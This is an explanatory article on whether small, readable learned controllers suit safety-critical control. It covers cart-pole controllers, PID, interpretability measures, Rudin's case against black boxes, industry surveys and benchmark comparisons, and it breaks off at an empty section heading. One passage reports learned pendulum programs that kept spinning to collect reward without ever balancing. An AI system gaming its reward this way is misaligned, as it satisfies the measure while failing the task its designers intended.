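# Simplicity and Interpretability as Criteria for Learned Controllers in Safety-Critical Control

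## What a learned controller is and how it is judged

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine into commands to it. Cruise control, for example, compares a car's speed with the speed the driver set and opens or closes the throttle to correct any difference. Engineers call the machine under control the plant, whether it is a car, a pendulum or a chemical reactor. The controller and plant form a closed loop because each command changes the plant, which affects the next measurements, and those determine the next command.

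Engineers traditionally work out a controller's rule themselves, from physics or by manual tuning. A learned controller gets its rule from data, through an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside the controller until it performs well in training. Where a failure can injure people or destroy equipment, some engineers will give up some performance for a learned controller that is small, is readable or needs little computation to train. These are separate demands, and one textbook problem shows how they differ.

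### A pole on a moving cart

Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020), in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight ways of building a controller that balances a pole hinged on top of a cart. The cart runs along a straight track, and the controller can only push it left or right, so it has to keep moving the cart back under the pole. Four numbers make up the state of the plant (the cart and pole): the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the cart's position and velocity. Anyone who knows the state can predict what a command will do without knowing the plant's history. The command is a force between −10 and +10 newtons, and the controller issues a new one every 0.025 seconds (the sampling period). A run fails if the pole tilts more than 0.7 radians (about 40 degrees) or the cart strays more than 2.4 metres from the centre.

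The workhorse of industry is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral, derivative. It takes an error e, the gap between the desired and the measured value of some quantity, and computes the command u as

u(t) = P·e(t) + I·∫e(t) dt + D·de(t)/dt

where P, I and D are gains that an engineer tunes. The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error that has piled up, the third to how fast the error is changing. Hein and colleagues cite a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers had this structure. The cart-pole has two quantities to hold at zero, the angle and the position, so they ran two PID controllers side by side and added the outputs.

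A linear controller drops the accumulated error and multiplies each state variable by a fixed gain. In the usual notation u = −Kx, where x is the state and K the list of gains. Hein and colleagues got theirs from a standard calculation, the linear quadratic regulator. It takes a linear model of the plant and finds the gains with the lowest total cost, the cost growing with the square of the deviations and of the commands. The result was

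u = 38.8 × angle + 10.1 × angular velocity + 2.8 × position + 3.9 × velocity

In an invented example, the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right and is tipping further at 0.1 radians per second, while the cart is 0.2 metres right of centre and rolling left at 0.3 metres per second. Then u = 1.94 + 1.01 + 0.56 − 1.17 = 2.34, which is a gentle push to the right if the output is in newtons. Anyone can check this arithmetic by hand, but understanding it is a little harder because the position term, counterintuitively, returns the cart to the centre by first pushing it further right. That push tips the pole to the left, and the cart then has to roll left to catch it.

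A neural network can do the same job from the same four inputs. Suppose it has two hidden layers of 16 neurons each and one output neuron. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first layer has 4 × 16 weights and 16 constants, or 80 parameters. The second has 16 × 16 + 16 = 272, and the output neuron has 17. The network therefore has 369 parameters, compared with four for the linear controller. With 64 neurons per layer, it would have 4,545. Anyone can print all 369 numbers, but there is no short way to work out from them how the controller behaves.

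### Where the rule comes from

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, which practitioners call a policy, by trial and error. Each command earns a numerical reward, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make commands that led to more reward more likely. The total reward over a run is called the return. Hein and colleagues gave a reward of 0 while the pole was near upright and the cart near the centre, −0.1 elsewhere, and −1 for every step after a failure. They also discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, so a penalty 100 steps (2.5 seconds) ahead counts about a twentieth as much as an immediate one. An untrained policy drops the pole repeatedly, which is harmless in a simulator, but such trial and error would be unacceptable in a power plant. Training in simulation avoids the danger, but El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, warns that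 the resulting policy may fail on the real machine because its dynamics differ from the simulated ones. Hein and colleagues instead learned from a fixed log of past operation.

Imitation starts from an expert controller that already works, often a large network, and fits a new controller, the student, to its commands. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the student on a record of the states the expert visits and the command it gives in each. But one small error can carry the student into a state the expert never visited, for which there is no recorded command. DAgger, a later method, lets the student control the system while the expert supplies the right command for each state the student reaches. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, fitted roughly 40,000 small policies by imitation and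 found DAgger better than cloning on both classic control tasks and simulated robots.

The loop also makes agreement with the original controller an unreliable measure of how well a copy performs. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) copied a network that lands a simulated spacecraft. One copy was a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a command. Another was a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum for each possible command and picks the highest. The tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states and the regression in 73.0%, yet the tree collected 45.6% of the network's return and the regression 198.4%. Performance evidently depends more on where the disagreements occur and what the plant does next than on how many there are.

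Model predictive control plans each command instead of computing it from the state with a fixed formula. At each step, a program uses a model of the plant to forecast the effects of candidate command sequences over a short horizon. It chooses the best sequence that respects the limits, applies only the first command, and repeats the process from the next measurement. Its performance therefore depends on the model's accuracy. Hein and colleagues tested a version that used a neural-network model of the cart and pole. When run on that same model, it had the lowest penalty of all eight methods, 1.25. On the benchmark's actual dynamics, its penalty rose to 4.20, worse than the plain linear controller's 3.01.

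### Four properties that get run together

A controller's simplicity is measured by counting the parameters in a linear rule or network, or the leaves in a decision tree. A leaf is the end of a branch and holds the command. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, prune trees that imitate networks and track the number of leaves; one cart-pole tree could be cut from eight leaves to six without losing performance. A count can omit parts of the controller. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) describes a controller for the video game Seaquest with two to four rules, where an earlier system needed 16. But those rules only choose among skills, and each skill is a neural network that is not included in the count.

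The amount of training a controller needs is a property of the learning process, not of the finished controller. It is best measured in seconds of operation on the real plant or, in simulation, in the number of steps. The log that Hein and colleagues used held 10,000 transitions, about 250 seconds of cart-pole time. For a physical cart-pole, they learned a one-line formula from about 17,000 samples, which a person had generated by driving the cart with a game pad. A small controller can still need a lot of training. Ringer and Tokic's trees copy networks that had to be trained first, so their total training includes that of the networks.

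Interpretability is how well a person can read the controller itself and predict what it will do. It differs from post-hoc explanation, which describes an opaque controller after training, for example by ranking the inputs that mattered most to a decision. Measuring interpretability requires human judgment, and the quickest method is to ask people for their opinion. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) collected answers from 19 AI experts on which of four types of policy was the most interpretable. The questionnaire stated that they did not have to read the policies carefully, so it measured their impressions.

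A reading test, in which people work out a controller's output themselves, is more demanding. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave 15 participants a tree, a list of rules and a network, all for the cart-pole, and asked them to work out the command in five states. The tree and the list got higher ratings and took less time than the network, even though the network had been stripped down and its weights simplified. When participants saw the full version afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. But a reading test can also make a controller seem more interpretable than it is. Qian and colleagues had 50 people trace a tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man. Its branches test whether values such as "feature 13" exceed some threshold. These features are outputs of an image-processing network and have no stated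 meaning, so a participant could follow every branch correctly without learning anything about how the player avoids ghosts.

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a controller's size as a proxy for its readability. Ringer and Tokic concede that nobody has yet checked their leaf counts against human understanding. Kohler and colleagues object to counting nodes alone, because a person tracing one decision reads only one path through a tree. They write every policy out as plain step-by-step code, then use computing time to estimate the effort of following one decision and file size to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy. Trees took less computing time than networks, but networks sometimes had smaller files than trees with a similar number of parameters.

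The remaining property is verifiability, which requires a specification, a precise statement of what must or must never happen. El Mabsout's example is an oven whose temperature must stay below 400°F at all times. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the specification holds for every state in a given set, whereas testing checks only some of them. Verifiability is measured by whether a tool finds a proof and how long it takes. Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random questions per task about whether any state in a given region could make the policy issue a command in a given range. For the networks, the time needed to rule this out grew roughly exponentially with size.

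Questions like these concern only the controller. Proving that the pole never falls also requires a model of the cart and pole, and a tool that encloses the reachable set, meaning all the states the closed loop can enter from given starting states. The proof is only as reliable as the model. Readability and verifiability tend to go together, although a proof tool does not need a controller that people can read. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, judge that symbolic systems, which work by explicit rules, are often more transparent and easier to verify, while machine-learned systems typically scale better.

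### Safety-critical tasks and the trouble with averages

A control task is safety-critical when a failure can injure people or destroy equipment. Tasks with nearly the same equations can differ in this respect. A pole that falls over on a laboratory bench does no harm, but a Segway-like vehicle, which poses much the same balancing problem, can injure its rider. Farrell and colleagues discuss, among other cases, a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no satellite positioning and the worst outcome of a failure is a fire or an explosion.

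Learned controllers are usually judged by average return, which is a poor measure for safety-critical balancing tasks because it can hide occasional failures. In the standard benchmark, the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the controller earns one point per step, and a run ends after 500 steps or as soon as the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves the central stretch of the track. The Farama Foundation sets the reward threshold at 475. A controller that balanced for all 500 steps in 95 runs out of 100 but dropped the pole after ten steps in the other five would average 475.5 and pass. Ringer and Tokic report a milder case from real results, with 500 ± 0 for a cart-pole network and 488 ± 59 for the tree that copied it. Since no run can score above 500, the tree must have ended some runs early. Its average is only 2.4% lower, but a vehicle that failed in this way would sometimes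 fall over with its rider.

Even a perfect test score does not prove that a controller is reliable. If a controller fails with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million runs without a failure. At 500 commands per run and 0.025 seconds per command, that takes 434 days of uninterrupted balancing. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) concludes that plain random testing will inevitably fall short of the guarantees that highly reliable systems need. The method in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) needs orders of magnitude fewer samples. It learns to steer the simulated environment towards failures and then corrects the estimated failure rate for that steering, though it can only find failures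 that the simulator can produce.

The failure rate may also change during training. *Trial without Error* (2017) examined an agent that had already mastered the video game Pong, and found that its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The rate of catastrophic attempts fell only when the experimenters set the learning rate to zero, which suggests that the agent kept forgetting what it had learned about rare dangers. Further training therefore makes a measured failure rate out of date, because the rate applies only to the parameters that were tested.

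## The case for simple controllers and the objections to it

The main reason people care what is inside a controller is that tests cannot cover every situation it will meet. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. Safety is one of their examples, because nobody can list all the ways a complex system may fail. Someone who understands how the system makes decisions might notice a danger that nobody thought to test for.

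Incompleteness in this sense differs from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the error in a missile's estimated position and reason with it, but they cannot do this for a hazard they have not thought of. Doshi-Velez and Kim also say that some systems, such as aircraft collision avoidance, need no explanation, because people may trust a system after enough study and use even if it is imperfect. Their argument therefore covers only safety-critical controllers whose specifications and tests omit something important.

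### Inspection and fault-finding

The most direct reason to want a readable controller is that an engineer can check it before use and, after an accident, find the part that caused it. Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, add that an engineer should be able to change the controller and understand the consequences. Hein and colleagues, who work at Siemens, say that industrial experts are more likely to deploy a learned controller they can understand, but they do not test this claim.

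A short program from Bosio and Mueller scored best in its search, yet a reader can find a flaw in it within a minute by reading it. The program swings a pendulum up from below and balances it upright, using a motor too weak to lift it in one go. Within 0.5 radians of upright, the program applies a linear rule much like the one for the cart-pole. Everywhere else, it applies full torque in the direction the pendulum is already moving, which adds energy with each swing. But if the pendulum hangs perfectly still, it has no direction of motion, so the program commands no torque and the pendulum never starts. The flaw is minor because a slight knock would start a real pendulum.

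The example also supports the objection that a readable controller can be wrong. Readability helps only if someone reads the controller and knows enough to recognise the mistake. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk. The rule "asthma lowers the risk" is easy to read, but seeing why it is dangerous requires some knowledge of how hospitals treat these patients.

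Lipton's better-known objection is that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because a long enough list or a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also splits transparency into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and step has its own meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it converges to a single solution. The four-gain controller for the cart-pole has all three properties. The Ms. Pac-Man tree that tests "feature 13" is not decomposable, even if a person can easily trace its branches.

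A controller's size matters less for tracing a failure than for inspecting the controller before use. In a balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves, ten yes-or-no tests determine each command, so an engineer can easily reconstruct a single decision, whereas checking the tree in advance means considering all 1,024 leaves. Reconstructing one decision is rarely enough to explain a failure, however. The cart-pole controller issues 40 commands per second, so if a fall takes two seconds to develop, the engineer has to work out which of 80 decisions mattered.

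Experiments are needed to establish whether readable controllers help engineers find faults. Doshi-Velez and Kim rank evidence by how close it comes to the real task. The best evidence comes from experts doing their actual job. Here, an experiment could give control engineers a controller with a planted fault and test whether they find it. Simpler tasks for lay people, such as predicting a model's output, rank second. Proxies such as the number of leaves in a decision tree rank last and involve no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once human experiments have validated the type of model.

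### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against keeping a network for its performance and adding a post-hoc explanation. She first argues that an explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user does not know which.

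An explanation can match a model's outputs without describing how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses only age and criminal history can appear to use race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through such correlations.

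Her alternative is to use a model that people can read. She calls it a myth that such models are generally less accurate, which is the usual objection. Her claim is strongest for structured data whose inputs have natural meanings. On data from Broward County in Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models then exposed errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions considerably.

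Rudin also offers a technical reason why accurate simple models should exist. A finite dataset rarely singles out one best model. Many models, some of them very different from each other, will score within a small margin of the best, and she calls this collection the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This is a conjecture about what is likely, and it does not say how to find the simple model. One way is to search for the model that minimises

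share of training cases misclassified + λ × size

where size could be the number of leaves in a tree. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth having only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The problem is computationally hard in general, although the algorithm behind the three Florida rules solved its version in under a minute. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more computing, expertise and staff time, but considers this cheaper than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting.

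She derives a possible legal rule from this, under which nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. Neither version would ban a network that outperforms the interpretable models.

In the remaining cases the network performs better, and better performance can itself be a form of safety. Lipton, writing before Rudin, warned that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model able to match or surpass people at complex tasks. He suggested that insisting on transparency to win doctors' trust could get in the way of better health care. Rejecting an opaque controller could likewise mean giving up one that recovers from a harder knock or stops a vehicle sooner. A simplified copy of a network can also be more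 dangerous than the original, like the cart-pole tree that ended some runs early when its network did not. Rudin writes that she has yet to meet a high-stakes problem that needs a black box, but the experience she cites is in health care, criminal justice, energy reliability and finance, not controllers.

### From classification to control

Most of Rudin's examples are single predictions, and often a person makes the final decision. A judge who can read a risk score can see that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime and allow for that. Similarly, Farrell and colleagues describe DAISY, a prototype for hospital emergency departments that applies rules written by clinicians and leaves the judgement to a clinician. Nobody can review a cart-pole controller's commands at 40 per second, so its readability is useful only before and after the run.

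Her case against post-hoc explanations applies well to controllers. If an explanation misdescribes a tenth of a controller's decisions, it will be wrong about 50 times, on average, in a 500-step run, and those errors may include the steps that led to a failure. The objection no longer applies if the engineer discards the network and runs a simple copy of it instead. The copy is then the controller, so what matters is how well it controls the plant, not how faithfully it reproduces the network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 34 works that train a readable copy of an opaque policy and 54 that learn a readable policy directly.

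The claim about accuracy is harder to transfer to control because, as the spacecraft example showed, accuracy on separate cases is a poor guide to how well a controller performs. Rudin's formula would therefore need the return or the failure rate in place of the share of cases misclassified, and measuring either means running the closed loop. Her argument from finite data also weakens when a simulator can produce as much data as needed. On the other hand, a controller, unlike a classifier, can use feedback to correct small errors at the next step, so quite different rules may keep the same pole upright.

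Classical control offers some evidence for this. In *Give us PID controllers and we can control the world*, Hägglund and Guzmán report a comparison of PID controllers with linear controllers of any complexity on 124 simulated industrial processes. The measure was total error after a sudden disturbance, and both kinds of controller had to remain stable if the process differed somewhat from its model. The improvement over PID never exceeded 50%. Hägglund and Guzmán conclude that PID is close to optimal for most linear processes, but this overstates the result if the gap can approach 50%. They also accept that model predictive control may be better when a process is severely nonlinear, and that a single PID controller cannot compete with it on large problems with many interacting variables.

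Rudin also notes that a model with more inputs is more exposed to data-entry errors. If clerks make mistakes in 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Similarly, a control rule with fewer inputs depends on fewer sensors that could give it a wrong reading.

### Proofs and simulator errors

Small controllers are also easier to prove safe because a proof tool has fewer cases to check, as Kohler and colleagues' timings showed. This is a reason to make controllers small, but it is little reason to make them readable. A tool can prove a property of a network that nobody understands, and a readable formula may have no safety proof because nobody has a good model of the plant.

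A proof also covers only what the specification states. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for catching debris in orbit, with 20 written requirements such as avoiding collisions and touching the target in the right place. They checked the system by analysing it in advance and monitoring it as it ran. Some requirements that had appeared satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware. A proof is much stronger than a person's reading of the controller for checking a stated requirement, but a reader who knows the machine has the advantage when a requirement is missing or the model is wrong.

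Another argument for simplicity is that a smaller controller should lose less performance when it moves from an inaccurate simulator to the real plant. Training favours any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong, and a controller with many parameters can represent more of it. Hein and colleagues' planner performed poorly outside its own learned model, which fits this argument but does not prove it, because a planner differs from a linear rule in more than flexibility.

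Small controllers can also exploit flaws in the reward. Bosio and Mueller had to adjust their pendulum reward by trial and error, and a common result was a program of a few lines that kept the pendulum spinning indefinitely. The spinning pendulum earned extra reward each time it passed through the upright position, without ever balancing. Having few parameters may limit how finely a controller can exploit a simulator's errors, but it does not make the reward or the simulator correct.

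### Tuning, hardware and certification

Industry's preference for simple controllers is well documented. The 97% figure for PID comes from *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, a 2002 paper by Desborough and Miller, two engineers at the automation company Honeywell. The figure is based on a 2000 survey of 11,600 controllers at 18 facilities. In 2024, Hägglund and Guzmán put PID's share of industrial control at more than 90%, but they do not report a new survey.

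Desborough and Miller give three reasons for PID's dominance. It works very well in the vast majority of applications, it is easy to understand, and it comes preprogrammed in every industrial control system. Installing anything else could take up to a hundred times the effort. PID's 97% share therefore reflects convenience as well as a preference for readable controllers.

Easy tuning matters because plants change as equipment wears out or gets replaced. Hägglund and Guzmán point out that plant staff can switch a PID controller to manual, adjust its gains and switch it back without a jolt, and that most of them know how each gain affects the behaviour. More complicated controllers often need outside consultants. Many learned controllers also need a model of the plant for training or verification. Desborough and Miller found that such models existed for far less than 1% of the processes under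 basic control, and that the engineering work to build one cost $250 to $1,000 for each input-output pair.

Yet being easy to tune does not mean that anyone tunes them well. Desborough and Miller also graded a separate sample of 26,000 PID controllers:

| Grade | Share of controllers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 16% |
| Acceptable | 16% |
| Fair | 22% |
| Poor | 10% |
| Open loop (in manual mode or stuck at a limit for much of the time) | 36% |

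Only about a third of the controllers performed acceptably. Some of the open-loop controllers were meant to be off, such as those that plants use only at start-up, but many were obsolete or had problems that kept operators from switching them on. A typical engineer looked after several hundred controllers, which left little time for many of them. Companies have since adopted software that detects poor performance. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), the chemical company BASF monitors more than 30,000 control loops at its Ludwigshafen site alone.

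Repeated tuning is also less practical outside such plants. In *Industry engagement with control research*, Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020) contrast a chemical reactor, which can justify an engineer on site, with a car or a medical implant, where thousands of copies run the same algorithm and changing it means an expensive recall. The manufacturer has to get the controller right before release, so ease of validation matters more than ease of adjustment.

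Hardware also limits the choice of controller. Processors inside machines are often several generations behind those in desktop computers, partly because they must survive harsh conditions and, in safety-critical uses, pass a long certification process. Some thermostat makers were still using 8-bit chips in 2012. These limits are a reason to avoid large networks and controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every step, but they hardly affect small networks. The 369 parameters of the cart-pole network described earlier take up about 1.5 kilobytes at four bytes each.

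Certification favours established designs. Samad and colleagues report that commercial aircraft still use gain-scheduled PID control, which switches between sets of PID gains as flight conditions change. They attribute this at least partly to certification requirements and the slow verification and validation that go with them, which can take longer than designing the controller. The obstacle they describe is the work of producing evidence, and a simple controller can reduce that work even if no one reads the controller itself. Aircraft makers do use advanced control methods extensively during design and verification, where the methods do not have to control an aircraft in flight.

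Refineries, petrochemical plants and paper machines, by contrast, already run model predictive control. In a 2018 survey by Samad and colleagues, 66 members of an industry committee rated the practical impact of different control methods. 91% rated the current impact of PID as high, against 62% for model predictive control, but for future impact the figures were 78% and 85%. These are the opinions of one committee, but its members evidently did not regard simplicity as decisive. Desborough and Miller note that the process industries also combine the two methods, usually with model predictive control setting the targets for PID controllers.

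## Linear and hand-tuned controllers against deep networks in simulation

Industrial plants rarely run a simple controller and a complex one on the same task under the same conditions, but simulators make such comparisons easy. Around 2017, researchers usually tested learned controllers on a set of simulated robots from the OpenAI Gym benchmark collection, which had to walk, hop or swim forward in the MuJoCo physics simulator. At each step, the controller receives the robot's joint positions and velocities, and for some robots its contacts with the ground, and returns a torque for each joint. The reward is mostly for forward speed. Every well-known success on these robots had used a multi-layer neural network, so many researchers believed that such movements required one.

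### Linear rules for walking robots

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, trained linear policies on six of the robots, with one gain for every pairing of a measurement with a joint. HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner, has 17 measurements and six joints, so its policy has 102 gains and six constants. They also tried a slightly richer policy that approximates radial basis functions (RBFs). It applies a linear rule to the sines of many random mixtures of the measurements. The mixtures are fixed, so training adjusts only the linear rule.

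They compared the linear and RBF policies with published scores for networks trained by TRPO, a leading method at the time. With the random exploration used in training switched off, the linear policy scored 3,651 on the one-legged Hopper, compared with the network's 3,668. It scored 5,234 to the network's 5,594 on the two-legged Walker2d, and 4,149 to 4,800 on HalfCheetah. The RBF policy beat the network on five of the six robots. The simple policies, particularly the linear ones, also trained almost 20 times faster.

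Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, simplified the training as well. Most reinforcement learning varies the commands and works out which ones earned reward. Random search, a technique at least 50 years old, varies the gains instead and looks only at the return of each whole run. Their version works as follows:

1. Set every gain in the table of gains M to zero.
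2. Draw N random directions. Each direction δ is a table of random numbers with the same shape as M.
3. For each direction, run the robot once with gains M + νδ and once with M − νδ, where ν is a small number, and record the returns r₊ and r₋.
4. Keep the b directions whose better run scored highest.
5. Update the gains with the formula below and go back to step 2.

M ← M + α / (b·σ) × Σ (r₊ − r₋)·δ

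Here α is the step size, and σ is the standard deviation of the 2b returns from the directions kept. Late in training, a small change in the gains can make the robot fall, so returns vary widely, and dividing by σ keeps the steps from becoming too large. The method also rescales each measurement using its running mean and spread. Otherwise a measurement between 90 and 100 would outweigh one between −1 and 1. Without this rescaling, Mania and colleagues could not train a linear policy for the Humanoid, the most complex robot.

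In an invented example without rescaling, a controller has two gains, M = (0.5, −0.2), with ν = 0.05, α = 0.02, three directions and b = 2.

| Direction δ | Gains M + νδ | r₊ | Gains M − νδ | r₋ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, −0.5) | (0.55, −0.225) | 120 | (0.45, −0.175) | 100 |
| (−0.4, 0.8) | (0.48, −0.16) | 100 | (0.52, −0.24) | 120 |
| (0.2, 0.6) | (0.51, −0.17) | 80 | (0.49, −0.23) | 70 |

The last direction drops out because its better run scored only 80. The other four returns have a standard deviation of 10, so the factor in front of the sum is 0.02 / (2 × 10) = 0.001. The sum is 20 × (1.0, −0.5) − 20 × (−0.4, 0.8) = (28, −26), and the new gains are (0.528, −0.226).

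Mania and colleagues concluded that random search matched the state of the art, but their own figures are more mixed. They compared it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a strong deep method of the time, whose scores they estimated from published graphs. With the same number of simulated steps, random search scored 3,306 against SAC's roughly 3,000 on Hopper, and 4,205 against 3,500 on Walker2d. It scored slightly lower on the four-legged Ant, with 2,072 against 2,500, and much lower on HalfCheetah, with 5,024 against 11,500.

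Random search's clearest advantage was its low computing time. To reach a score of 6,000 on the Humanoid, it took a median of 21 minutes on a machine with 48 processors, or about 16 hours of processor time. Evolution Strategies, a similar search over the weights of a network, used 240 hours. But random search needed about 142,600 simulated runs to reach that score, slightly more than the roughly 130,000 that Mania and colleagues estimated for Rajeswaran's method. A physical robot could not withstand the falls in that many runs.

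Because each run took little compute, Mania and colleagues could repeat the training with 100 random seeds, where other researchers typically used three to six. Training was unreliable even though the policies were simple. It succeeded about 70% of the time on most robots but only 20% of the time on Walker2d. Some of the Humanoid policies hopped on one leg or walked backwards.

They also tested the search on a small, unstable linear system whose best controller is known. Random search found nearly optimal gains, but estimating a model of the system and calculating the gains from it took orders of magnitude less data.

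### A gait without feedback

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, removed the robot's state from the policy altogether. Their controller is open-loop, meaning that it plays a rhythm fixed in advance, whatever happens to the robot. Each joint i follows

desired position = aᵢ · sin(θ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

where aᵢ is the size of the swing, φᵢ its timing relative to the other joints and bᵢ its centre. The phase θ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, roughly matching a leg's swing through the air and its push against the ground. All the joints share these two speeds. A conventional controller beneath the policy measures the joints and turns the desired positions into torques, so the complete system still uses some feedback.

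The oscillator policy has about a dozen parameters, on average 27,000 times fewer than SAC. For the Swimmer, two sine waves at 0.62 cycles per second are enough, with the second shifted by 0.95 of a cycle. After a million training steps, the oscillators averaged 356 on the Swimmer, compared with 240 for SAC. Training them on HalfCheetah took two minutes on a CPU, while SAC took 30 minutes on a GPU.

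Raffin and colleagues then corrupted one sensor by adding noise, fixing it at zero, or fixing it at a large constant value. SAC's performance fell rapidly. Among the policies that use sensors, the linear policies from random search and the networks trained by PPO, another popular deep method, degraded least. The oscillators were unaffected because they don't use the sensor. Random pushes did reduce the oscillators' performance, and they cannot recover from a fall.

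The oscillators were robust because they ignored the sensor, not because they had few parameters. When Raffin and colleagues trained SAC with noise on the same sensor, it learned to disregard that input and largely kept its performance. The sensor was not essential to the task, so the experiment is weak evidence of what happens when a controller loses a sensor it needs. The oscillators did transfer better to a physical four-legged robot, which walked at 0.36 metres per second with them and 0.04 with SAC.

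### How the scores compare today

Deep methods have improved since the experiments with linear policies. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced SimbaV2, a version of SAC that constrains the size of the network's weights and internal signals to keep training stable. It also reports scores for TD7, another deep method. The table compares the SimbaV2 and TD7 scores with the results from Raffin and colleagues. All scores are average returns after a million steps on the same version of the robots.

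| Robot | Linear, random search | Oscillators | SAC | SimbaV2 | TD7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,241 | 1,235 | 4,514 | 7,429 | 8,509 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,195 | 2,400 | 10,538 | 12,022 | 17,433 |
| Hopper | 2,538 | 1,241 | 4,039 | 4,054 | 3,511 |
| Walker2d | 444 | 1,508 | 3,192 | 6,938 | 6,096 |

The best deep method scores about seven times as much as the linear policy on Ant, eight times on HalfCheetah and nearly 16 times on Walker2d. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (February 2026) still used the same TD7 scores for comparison. But PPO, another deep method, scored only 1,744 on HalfCheetah after a million steps in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), less than the linear policy.

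Part of the gap comes from how fast the methods learn rather than from the limits of linear rules. Mania and colleagues found linear policies that, with more training and the best settings, scored 11,389 on Walker2d and 11,600 on the Humanoid. Both scores exceed SimbaV2's after a million steps, although they are the best of many runs on an older version of the robots. On HalfCheetah, however, their best linear policy reached only 6,722, well below TD7, so more training may not close the gap there. A modest addition to the linear rule helps. In *SMoSE*, Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2024) switched among eight linear rules and scored 7,310 on HalfCheetah in a million steps.

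### Were the benchmarks too easy?

The early results show that a robot can run in simulation without a deep network, but the benchmarks made the task easier than it looks. Each robot starts in nearly the same position, and for several of them a trial ends as soon as the robot falls. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that policies trained this way worked only near the states they usually visited. A small push made the walker fall, and it could not get up. The swimmer could not turn back after the researchers changed its heading.

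The scores can also exaggerate how well a robot walks. The Humanoid earns 5 points for every step it stays upright, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000. Rajeswaran and colleagues used a success threshold of 5,280 and checked by eye that policies at this level could do the task. Mania and colleagues considered such thresholds meaningless for locomotion and raised theirs to 6,000. The oscillators can also score respectably without information about the robot's state, which suggests that the tasks where they do so are weak tests of feedback control.

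Rajeswaran and colleagues made the tasks harder. The walker sometimes started flat on the ground, the swimmer and ant started with random headings, and falling no longer ended the run. They also made some robots heavier or weaker. On the modified walker task, an RBF policy with 500 sine features scored best and a neural network came second. The linear policy could get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient. They then pushed the robots for half a second, a disturbance that was absent from training, and the policies trained from varied starts coped best with this.

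A linear rule therefore no longer matched the network, but a policy without trained hidden layers still did. That policy is simple to train but hard to interpret, because each of its 500 sines depends on a random mixture of joint angles and speeds. Rajeswaran and colleagues concluded that the original benchmarks could not show which kind of policy is best for control. Their modified tasks are better evidence, but they are also simulations, and the networks tested on them predate the recent deep methods.

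### Steering a simulated car

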